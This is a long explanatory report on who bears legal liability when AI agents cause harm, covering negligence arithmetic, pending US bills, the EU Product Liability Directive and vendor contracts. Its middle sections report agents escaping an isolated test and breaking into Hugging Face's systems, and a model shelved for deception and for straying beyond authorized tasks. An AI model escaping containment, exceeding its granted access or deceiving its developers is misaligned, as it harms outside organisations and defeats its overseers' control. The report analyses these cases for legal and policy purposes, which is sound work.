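Suppose the invented retailer could have had staff confirm each account closure before it took effect. At two minutes per closure and $30 an hour, 20,000 checks a year would cost $20,000. Suppose also that, without these checks, a mass closure of honest customers' accounts had a 5% chance of happening in any year and would cost those customers $1.8 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1.8 million, or $90,000 a year. The checks cost less than a quarter of that, so the retailer was negligent to skip them.

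The 5% is an assumption, but the step is worth its cost as long as the yearly chance is above about 1.1%, which is $20,000 divided by $1.8 million. Whether the step would work matters more, because its cost should be compared with the loss it would actually prevent. If tired staff approved almost anything the agent proposed and caught only one mass closure in five, the step would prevent just $18,000 of expected loss, less than it costs.

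The formula doesn't justify every safeguard. The table applies it to the invented retailer and counts only customers' losses, because those are the losses for which the retailer might have to compensate outsiders.

| Precaution (invented figures) | Yearly cost | Expected customer loss it prevents | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff confirm every account closure | $20,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
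| The same step, but staff catch one mass closure in five | $20,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Staff confirm every refund decision | $480,000 | $72,000 | No |
| Staff review 1,000 appeals a month, correcting half of the wrongful refusals | $30,000 | $36,000 | Yes, narrowly |

Checking all 40,000 monthly refund decisions would cost far more than the $6,000 a month that customers lose through wrongful refusals. Reviewing appeals costs less because the customers who complain identify the cases that need checking. Each appeal takes five minutes to review instead of two.

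Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They consider what a reasonable company would have done, and evidence of common practice can influence them. Guidance such as Singapore's framework could therefore matter in a lawsuit even though it is voluntary. A customer's lawyer could ask why the retailer ignored published advice to review an agent again after giving it a new tool.

Juries, like regulators, judge with hindsight. An estimate dated before the launch is one of the few things that can show what the company reasonably believed at the time.

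### The acceptance record as evidence

That estimate would be in the written risk acceptance, if the retailer had one. Customers' lawyers would ask for the document early in the case, and it could help either side.

A retailer accused of carelessly refusing one refund could use the record as evidence of care. It could show that it knew its error rate, that checking every decision would have cost several times the loss, and that it offered an appeal instead. Air Canada offered no comparable evidence about its chatbot.

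Customers can use the same page as evidence that the retailer knew the agent could make mistakes. A retailer that has written down a 0.5% error rate can't claim surprise when the agent wrongly refuses someone. The entry "Tests covered refund decisions only" is more damaging, because it shows the retailer knew nobody had tested the agent on anything else before the engineer gave it the power to close accounts.

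Keeping no record wouldn't solve this. The Tenth Circuit quoted an older rule that the law treats people as knowing what an inquiry would have revealed if a prudent person would have made that inquiry and could easily have done so. The retailer could easily have tested the agent on a sample of honest customers' accounts. Without a record, it would face the claim with no proof that it had considered the risks.

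The operator's position depends on what the record contains. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The court cited evidence that managers knew the fuel tank was dangerous and put off cheap repairs after weighing lives and injuries against profits. A retailer would also be in a weak position if its record showed that it had declined to spend $20,000 on a check when the expected loss to customers was $90,000, even though nobody's life was at stake. Choosing an appeals process over a $480,000 check would be much easier to defend.

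Companies sometimes try to keep such records out of court by sending them through a lawyer. But legal privilege protects requests for legal advice, and an ordinary decision to launch software usually doesn't qualify. US evidence rules generally stop customers from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence, so the retailer can start confirming closures the day after the disaster without that counting as an admission.

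### Permission on someone else's system

An internal sign-off covers only what the organization has the right to allow. A retailer's director can give an agent access to the retailer's order records. If the agent also logs in to a delivery company's website to trace parcels, the delivery company decides whether to allow that, regardless of what the director approved.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent in its Comet browser that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon said that it had told Perplexity to stop, and that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for customers, who have the right to use their accounts. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the customers' permission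 but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the injunction, and neither order finally decided the case.

Amazon had some support from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court held that a company broke hacking law when it kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stay out. Perplexity's best argument, which is about policy, is that if a shop can exclude every agent it doesn't own, customers can use software to compare prices only where the shop allows it.

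Congress could change the rule. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to admit customers' registered agents on the same terms as the customers, according to the law firm DWT. Providers of those agents would owe their users duties of loyalty and care. Riedl and Desai show why loyalty matters with the example of an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450. The agent might buy the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with the seller, and the customer might never know.

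The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when DWT wrote about it. DWT says the bill doesn't settle when an agent's purchase binds the customer, or who bears the loss if the agent misunderstands an instruction such as "book a good hotel in New York".

### When nobody intended the harm

Perplexity meant its agent to shop on Amazon, but in a July 2026 case, nobody seems to have meant the agents to enter another company's systems. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to DWT. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan,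 2026) reported that Anthropic's models also escaped from tests and breached other organizations.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally access" a computer without authorization. Prosecutors would have had an obvious case against an OpenAI employee who broke into Hugging Face on purpose, but the people who ran OpenAI's test intended to run a test. The agents may have pursued access in some sense, but prosecutors can't charge software, and nobody has established that a court would treat an agent's goals as its company's intent.

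Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking law in cases involving AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He pointed to state tort law, which covers negligence, and the FTC's powers as other possible recourse for victims.

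Hugging Face might argue, for example, that a reasonable company would have isolated the test better. Zweifel-Keegan calls the agents "improperly sandboxed", and if that is right, somebody approved a test that gave the agents more access than the approver realized. He reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It reportedly covers safety controls on agents and the incidents in which agents left their test environments. The investigation doesn't show that any of them broke the law.

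Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might act in a way that would be criminal for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Negligence law doesn't always make someone liable, because it requires that somebody was careless. If a company isolates its test as well as any expert would recommend, and an agent still gets out and wrecks a stranger's business, the stranger may have to bear the loss because nobody intended the harm and everybody took reasonable care.

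One reply is that the law often leaves people with losses like this. If a well-maintained tree falls on a neighbour's car in a storm, the tree's owner usually owes nothing. But when a person breaks into a computer system and wrecks it, the victim can at least sue that person. An agent can do the same damage by similar steps and leave the victim with no one to sue, like the car's owner. Unlike a storm, the agent was also running because a company chose to run it and expected to benefit.

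### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close part of the gap by amending the hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers liable, in criminal and civil cases, for hacking by AI agents. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a separate test for each:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
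- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

The test for developer liability is easier to meet. It is a negligence test, based on what the developer "should have known" and whether it had "reasonable safeguards", while the operator's test depends on actual knowledge. A company that rents an agent without knowing it can hack might escape liability, even if it could have found out by asking the vendor a few questions. That may be fair to small businesses, but it also gives operators a reason not to ask.

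OpenAI would have faced both legal tests over the Hugging Face incident, because it had developed the agents and was running them. It would probably have been easy to prove that OpenAI knew what the agents could do, so a case against it as a developer would have depended on how well it had isolated the evaluation.

An acceptance record could be decisive evidence against an operator under this bill. If a director signed a page that listed "may break into other companies' systems" among the accepted risks, a prosecutor would have most of the proof that the director knew of the risk. A sensible director would refuse to accept it and have the agent's network access removed, but a less sensible one would only delete the line from the record. According to 葉, Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which makes both responses more likely.

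The bill is at an early stage and has opponents. Hawley's office announced it on 1 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that the senators had introduced it. At Hawley's hearing the day before, most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China instead, according to Roll Call. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc describes the draft as holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, which would be strict liability and belongs with the law on defective products.

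### The argument that existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that liability will keep companies careful. Ferguson accepts that new powers might be necessary one day, but only if existing law fails first, and he warns against letting today's large AI companies design the rules that will govern them.

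There are good reasons to leave this liability to the courts. They have dealt with railways, cars and computers by extending old principles case by case, and Ohm himself praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations. A statute written in 2026 for swarms of escaped test agents could look odd by 2030. Judges can also consider what a particular operator knew and did, which a general rule handles badly.

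The argument works best for an operator dealing with its own customers. State Farm, Air Canada and Google all lost under laws that weren't written for AI, and the invented retailer would probably lose too. The argument works less well for a stranger whose systems an agent has broken into. Negligence law makes creators liable only for what they build carelessly, and the injured company has to prove the carelessness using test plans, logs and approvals that the other side holds. Bessent described a broader liability to Congress, saying the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

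## When liability reaches the vendor and the model developer

Customers who can't prove that a company was careless may be able to bring a product liability claim instead. Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes, in some cases even if the maker took every reasonable precaution.

### Defects and strict liability

*Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) is one of the founding US cases on strict product liability. William Greenman was using a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and struck his forehead. California's Supreme Court held that he didn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless, only that it had sold the tool knowing buyers wouldn't inspect it for defects and that a defect had injured him.

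Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the *Greenman* opinion, had given the reasons for it almost twenty years earlier, in a case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. The company can inspect its bottling plant, which a waitress can't do. It can also insure itself and spread the cost of injuries over every bottle it sells, while a single injury may ruin the injured person.

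US law sorts defects into three kinds, and an agent could have any of them:

- A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item that departs from its design, such as a flaw in the glass of one bottle. Copies of a program are normally identical, so this kind will be rare in agents, though a corrupted installation at one customer would qualify.
- A design defect affects every copy. An agent might have one if it ignores its spending limit whenever a customer claims to be a manager.
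- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they could have avoided. A vendor that tested its agent only in English, and didn't mention this to a retailer with Spanish-speaking customers, might be liable for one.

The rule is strictest for manufacturing defects. For design defects, many US courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That involves much the same weighing of costs and benefits as a negligence case, so a "strict liability for AI" law may be less strict than it sounds.

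### Why software was long outside the rules

Product liability law developed around physical objects. Companies usually license software or provide it over the internet, which looks more like a service, and a customer who gets a bad service generally has to rely on contract or negligence claims. Product liability also mostly covers injury and property damage, while software failures tend to cause only financial loss.

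American judges also worried about treating information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents because the threat of such lawsuits could inhibit people from sharing ideas. But the court suggested that product liability might apply to software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

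Judges have begun to let product liability claims over AI go ahead. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense bond with a chatbot on the Character.AI platform, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). A federal judge allowed her product liability claim to proceed because the app could be a product and the claim concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed (UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. An agent that closes accounts should be an easier case than a chatbot, since closing an account expresses no idea that a court might want to protect.

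### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In Europe, Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985, has settled the question by listing software among the products it covers. Its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems, whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. The directive also treats the company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer.

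Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A directive binds governments, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline can't enforce it directly against a company. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

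A customer can claim against both the manufacturer of a finished product and the maker of a defective component that made the product defective. For a rented agent, that probably means the vendor and the model developer. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in how the vendor designed the whole agent. If both are liable, the customer can collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

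An operator can become a manufacturer too, if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Where no safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Rewriting a refund agent's greeting wouldn't count, but connecting the agent to a machine in the warehouse might well.

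Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence suited products that don't change after sale, but an agent can change every week. The new directive removes the defence for defects that come from software updates, or from a missing safety update, while the manufacturer still has control. A vendor that releases a faulty update therefore can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked well before the update. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

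Manufacturers can still avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under their control, didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. AI developers may argue that nobody could have predicted a particular behaviour in a model. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer can't rely on the defence if it skipped a well-known kind of test that would have revealed the defect. Member states can choose to exclude this defence.

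The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant can show that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. Such rules matter because, as *Liability Rules and Standards* from the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains, people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove that it caused the harm, or even to find out that a company used one.

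The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. The directive therefore excludes many of the harms that office agents are most likely to cause, such as wrongly refusing a refund or unfairly rejecting a job applicant.

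The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with some of those harms by setting rules on disclosure and presumptions for people who sue over AI under national negligence law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. People with financial losses still depend on each country's own rules about fault, contract and evidence.

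### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU AI Act relies on regulators and fines and does not compensate injured people, but the duties it assigns to providers and deployers can matter in a later lawsuit. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organization that operates the system.

For high-risk systems, most of the duties fall on the provider. It has to manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design, build in logging and human oversight, check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The operator has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, make sure any input data it controls is suitable, and keep the logs for at least six months. It also has to assign competent people to oversee the system, as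 described earlier.

The operator takes on the provider's duties in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a company rents a general office assistant and has it rank job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider of a hiring system that it didn't build. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An executive who approves a new use for an existing agent could therefore take on a provider's legal duties even if the code stays the same.

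The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed these duties. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts apply from 2 August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including providing documentation to companies that build on their models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, a threshold few operators will ever reach.

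Once the high-risk rules apply, they will also affect product liability. A court presumes a product defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. An injured person may therefore use a provider's failure to run a required test against it, even if no regulator noticed the failure.

### Mobley v. Workday

The US has no equivalent of either European law, but existing statutes can sometimes apply to a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, although it was never his prospective employer.

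US anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, in the legal sense of people or companies that act for it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers. Employers had allegedly let Workday decide whom to reject and whom to consider further, a traditional part of hiring. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which carries out the employer's own choices.

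In May 2025, she also let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that customers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Lin's distinction fits AI agents well, because the more a product decides for itself, the more its vendor resembles someone the operator has hired. Under it, the employer is still responsible for its own hiring. The distinction also depends on the wording of employment statutes, so a shop's customers couldn't simply rely on it to sue the vendor of a refund agent.

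### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability law for AI. Durbin argued in a release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, that lawsuits would force companies to develop their products with safety in mind. The bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

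Under the bill, a developer would be liable for harm caused by careless design, by inadequate instructions or warnings, or by a product that didn't match an express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable for a product in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The bill's definition of harm is much broader than the EU directive's because it includes financial and reputational injury.

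Someone alleging a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill states this requirement for negligent design claims but not for strict liability claims, so lawyers would argue about whether a customer could avoid it by suing under strict liability. Developers would have trouble denying responsibility for surprising behaviour, because the bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product".

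The rules for operators are much more lenient. An operator would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A modification is substantial if it changes what the system is for or how it works, and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated the change. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the operator from the lawsuit once the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the operator would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money.

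This protects a small business that uses an agent as intended, and it protects customers from being left with nobody to sue. But it gives developers a reason to describe the intended use very narrowly, because a customer that goes beyond that use starts to look like one that has modified the agent. It also gives operators little reason to check an agent that they use exactly as intended. State law could still give them a reason, since Durbin and Hawley's bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would displace only state laws that conflict with it.

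The bill is oddly worded for cases where both companies are at fault. It would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability ordinarily lets a victim collect the full amount from either defendant, while liability for a portion doesn't, so a court would have to choose which rule applies.

Durbin and Hawley say their bill would also set a four-year deadline for lawsuits and require foreign developers to name someone in the US who can receive legal papers. The law would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

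### The CLAIM Act and its rivals

Lori Trahan's strict-liability draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, is aimed more directly at agents. She released it for discussion on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

Strict rules like this differ in what the victim still has to prove. Suppose an agent closes an honest customer's account because her purchases really did look like fraud. If she has to prove a defect, she may lose, since even a well-designed agent will sometimes make that mistake. If she only has to prove that the agent caused her loss, she wins, and the developer has to compensate her even if the agent had no defect.

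A Senate proposal from early 2026 included limits on state AI laws as well as negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, wrote a model bill that treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model unless someone else changes the model in a substantial and unforeseeable way. Under that bill, developers, distributors and operators could all be liable, with shares that reflect how much each contributed.

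After the midterm elections, Claims Journal reported that Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Trahan's draft therefore has better prospects than most discussion drafts, but President Trump could veto it. His administration likes the idea of making developers pay for harm, as the draft would, but dislikes new rules.

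American law has no general rule yet on whether the developer or the operator pays. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful its developer has to be. Courts may be slow to set new ones, because judges can rule only on the cases brought to them. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators in a statement that this uncertainty could penalize the wrong companies and leave victims without compensation.

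### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should choose between defendants by placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society gets the same safety for less money.

Suppose 500 retailers use a model with a fault that makes it mistake holiday gift orders for fraud. The fault would cost each retailer's customers an expected $30,000 a year, or $15 million a year in total. The developer could fix it with $3 million of extra training and testing. Each retailer could instead pay staff $20,000 a year to confirm the agent's decisions, or $10 million a year in total.

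If the 500 retailers are liable, each will sensibly spend $20,000 to avoid a $30,000 loss, for a total of $10 million. If the developer is liable, it will spend $3 million on the correction to avoid $15 million in losses. The retailers could in theory pay the developer $6,000 each to do the work, but somebody would have to organize them, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

For harm caused by the permissions an agent was given, however, the argument favors holding the deploying organization liable. The hypothetical retailer could have withheld the power to close accounts at no cost and had the agent flag suspicious accounts for staff instead. The developer didn't know that the retailer had let the agent close accounts, and couldn't judge how much a closed account would cost a customer. If the developer had to pay for such mistakes anyway, it would raise its price for everyone, and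 careful retailers would subsidize careless ones.

| What goes wrong (invented examples) | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores limits in its instructions | Model developer | One correction helps every operator |
| New agents start with administrator access | Vendor | It chooses the default settings |
| The agent gets a new power without new tests | Operator | It grants the power and knows what the power can do |
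| The agent works from last year's refund policy | Operator | Only the operator knows that the policy changed |

Liability also matters because companies rarely receive the full benefit of making an agent safer. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) built an economic model of agents that act inside people's online accounts, mainly to study who should control access to those accounts. In their model, the company behind the agent invests too little in safety when other people bear some of the harm.

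Many failures have more than one cause. The hypothetical retailer gave its agent a power nobody had tested, and the model then misread gift orders. Either company could have prevented the closures. A court can divide the loss, but it must first determine how much of the agent's behaviour came from the model and how much from the instructions. The retailer's logs may not contain enough evidence to do that.

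### Objections to making developers pay

Developers of general-purpose models can reasonably object that they don't know how customers will use them. The same model may write birthday poems, rank job applicants and restart servers. The maker of a steel bar isn't liable for every badly designed bridge, and the EU's defence for component makers follows the same principle. The objection is good when the harm comes from an unusual use, but weaker for faults that appear in almost any use, such as inventing facts or exceeding a stated limit, because the developer can test for those without knowing the customer.

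A broader objection, which some evidence supports, is that liability discourages useful inventions. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek failed and the company went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won most of the cases but stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and so did other large suppliers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They found a large fall in implant inventions after the suppliers' risk rose.

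DuPont's position resembles that of a model developer whose customer builds a bad agent and goes bankrupt. But DuPont sold a material and had no further role in the implants, while the developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut a customer off. Implant materials were also a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it lost little revenue by leaving the market. Agents are central to the leading AI companies' plans, so those companies are less likely to withdraw. A small developer might still decide that medicine or finance isn't worth the risk.

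The RISE Act, a Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, would give developers immunity from civil liability for their products' errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used the product to serve a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish documentation that included the product's known limitations. They would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. This immunity makes sense if a trained person checks the output before relying on it, but it suits agents poorly because an agent may act before the professional has read anything.

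Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters (weights) for anyone to download and can't monitor the copies or take them back. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and sell the modified model. Holding the original developer fully liable could stop people from publishing models that researchers and small companies depend on. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

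That exemption may not cover a large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its other services. Once a model is published, only the vendor or operator can still change the copy in use, so one of them will more often be the party that can prevent harm most easily. The developer's last easy opportunity to prevent harm is the decision to publish, so that decision matters more than the decision to release a hosted model, which the developer can later withdraw.

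### The developer's own sign-off

A developer's decision to release a model is a sign-off too, and thousands of operators' approvals rest on it. At the leading companies, executives have made the decision after an internal review:

- Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. The company's leadership decided, and a committee of the board oversaw the process.
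- Anthropic's policy of May 2025 left the decision to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.
- Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before general release if a model had reached certain dangerous levels of capability.

Like the federal authorizations described earlier, these arrangements separate the people who test from those who decide whether to release. But those who decide work for a company that earns money from the release, and most people exposed to the risk are outside the company.

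A developer's safety review can end in a refusal to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters also cited findings of more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

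Operators would have had particular reason to care about the problem with authorized tasks. If a retailer limits its agent only through written instructions, and its vendor switches to a model that follows them less reliably, the agent is less constrained in practice even though the approval on file hasn't changed. OpenAI could detect the drop in reliability once, before release, for all its customers, most of whom would have needed their own tests to notice it.

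The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's standards can stop a release, at least when the company can replace the model fairly soon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Refusing would be harder if no replacement were coming and a competitor had just released something better. One refusal also doesn't show how many doubtful models a company has approved.

The US government has begun to arrange outside scrutiny of AI companies through a voluntary accord, which six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House in September. To carry it out, the six have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

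Given the order of those dates, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards. The companies will also be the auditors' clients. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional rules and a regulator that can punish them. An AI auditor would be a real check if it could see the unreleased model, report a disagreement to someone outside the company, and keep its job afterwards.

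Congress could turn some of this into law. The Great American AI Act, another draft that Trahan supports, would require large frontier developers to undergo third-party audits, report safety incidents and follow published plans for catastrophic risks, with civil penalties if they didn't (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, 2026). Stan reports that Senate negotiators want to go further and let the government block a release that the company has approved (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

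A release decision also leaves records that an injured person's lawyer would want. Under the AI LEAD Act, a strict liability claim depends on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, so the final test report could be the most important document in the case. In Europe, a court could order the developer to produce it.

### What the refund agent's customers could recover

Suppose first that the invented retailer is in the EU and the new directive applies. The 3,000 customers lost only money, so they have no claim under the directive against the vendor or model developer. They have a much better claim against the retailer under contract law. If closing the accounts had also erased family photographs that customers had stored there for printing, the directive would cover the loss of those files. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply, because deciding refunds isn't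 on its list of high-risk uses.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the customers' financial losses would count as harm. Liability would then depend on whether the engineer made a substantial modification when connecting the account-closing tool. If the vendor advertised the agent for "customer service, including account management", the vendor anticipated the change. In that case, the retailer could have itself dismissed from the federal claim, and the customers would have to prove that the agent itself was at fault. If the vendor's documentation limited the agent to refunds, the retailer would be liable as though it were the developer. The vendor would have a defence to the strict claim if the modification was the sole cause of the harm.

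The vendor's description of the agent's intended use could determine who defends a $1.8 million claim, and the operations director may never have read it. A director who signs off on an agent should attach that description to the approval, and anyone who later adds a tool should check that the description covers it.

Suppose the evidence shows that the model developer knew its model confused gift orders with fraud and warned nobody. The retailer was still careless to give the agent that power without testing it. A court might assign 70% of the loss to the retailer and 30% to the developer, or $1.26 million and $540,000. Where the law lets customers collect the full amount from either company, most would pursue the retailer because they know its name. The retailer would pay the full $1.8 million and then try to recover $540,000 from the developer, with which it may have no contract.

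## How contracts and insurance move the cost

When a court orders the hypothetical retailer to pay its customers $1.8 million, the retailer can try to recover part of the money from the vendor, and the vendor can try to recover part from the model developer. Each of them may also have an insurer. How much they recover depends mostly on contracts and policies they agreed to before the launch. The operations director may never have read these if the purchasing department handled the order.

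### What vendors and developers promise

A warranty is a promise about the product, and a customer can claim under the contract if the seller breaks it. In its *Main Services Agreement*, last updated on 1 June 2026, Salesforce promises that its services, which include AI agents, "will perform materially in accordance with the applicable Documentation". OpenAI makes almost the same promise in the May 2025 version of its business agreement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no promise about performance. The company supplies its services "as is" and disclaims that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". Those terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

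A vendor's promise that its agent will match the documentation gives a buyer little protection if the documentation is vague. If the manual describes an agent that "helps resolve refund requests", one that gets one request in 200 wrong still fits the description. A retailer that wants more protection needs a figure in the contract, such as an error rate below 1% on an agreed set of test cases. Vendors resist such figures. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists accuracy warranties and liability for statements the AI invents among the terms still in dispute, while clauses on disclosure, audits and incident reports are becoming standard.

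The remedy for a broken warranty may also be small. If Salesforce doesn't fix the problem within 30 days, the customer can end the contract and get back the fees it prepaid for the rest of the term. Suppose the invented retailer paid $300,000 for a year in advance and left after two months. It would get back $250,000 for the ten months of service it won't receive, but nothing towards the $1.8 million. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) similarly lets new customers of its customer-service agent, Fin, reclaim up to $1 million within 90 days, but only money they spent on Fin.

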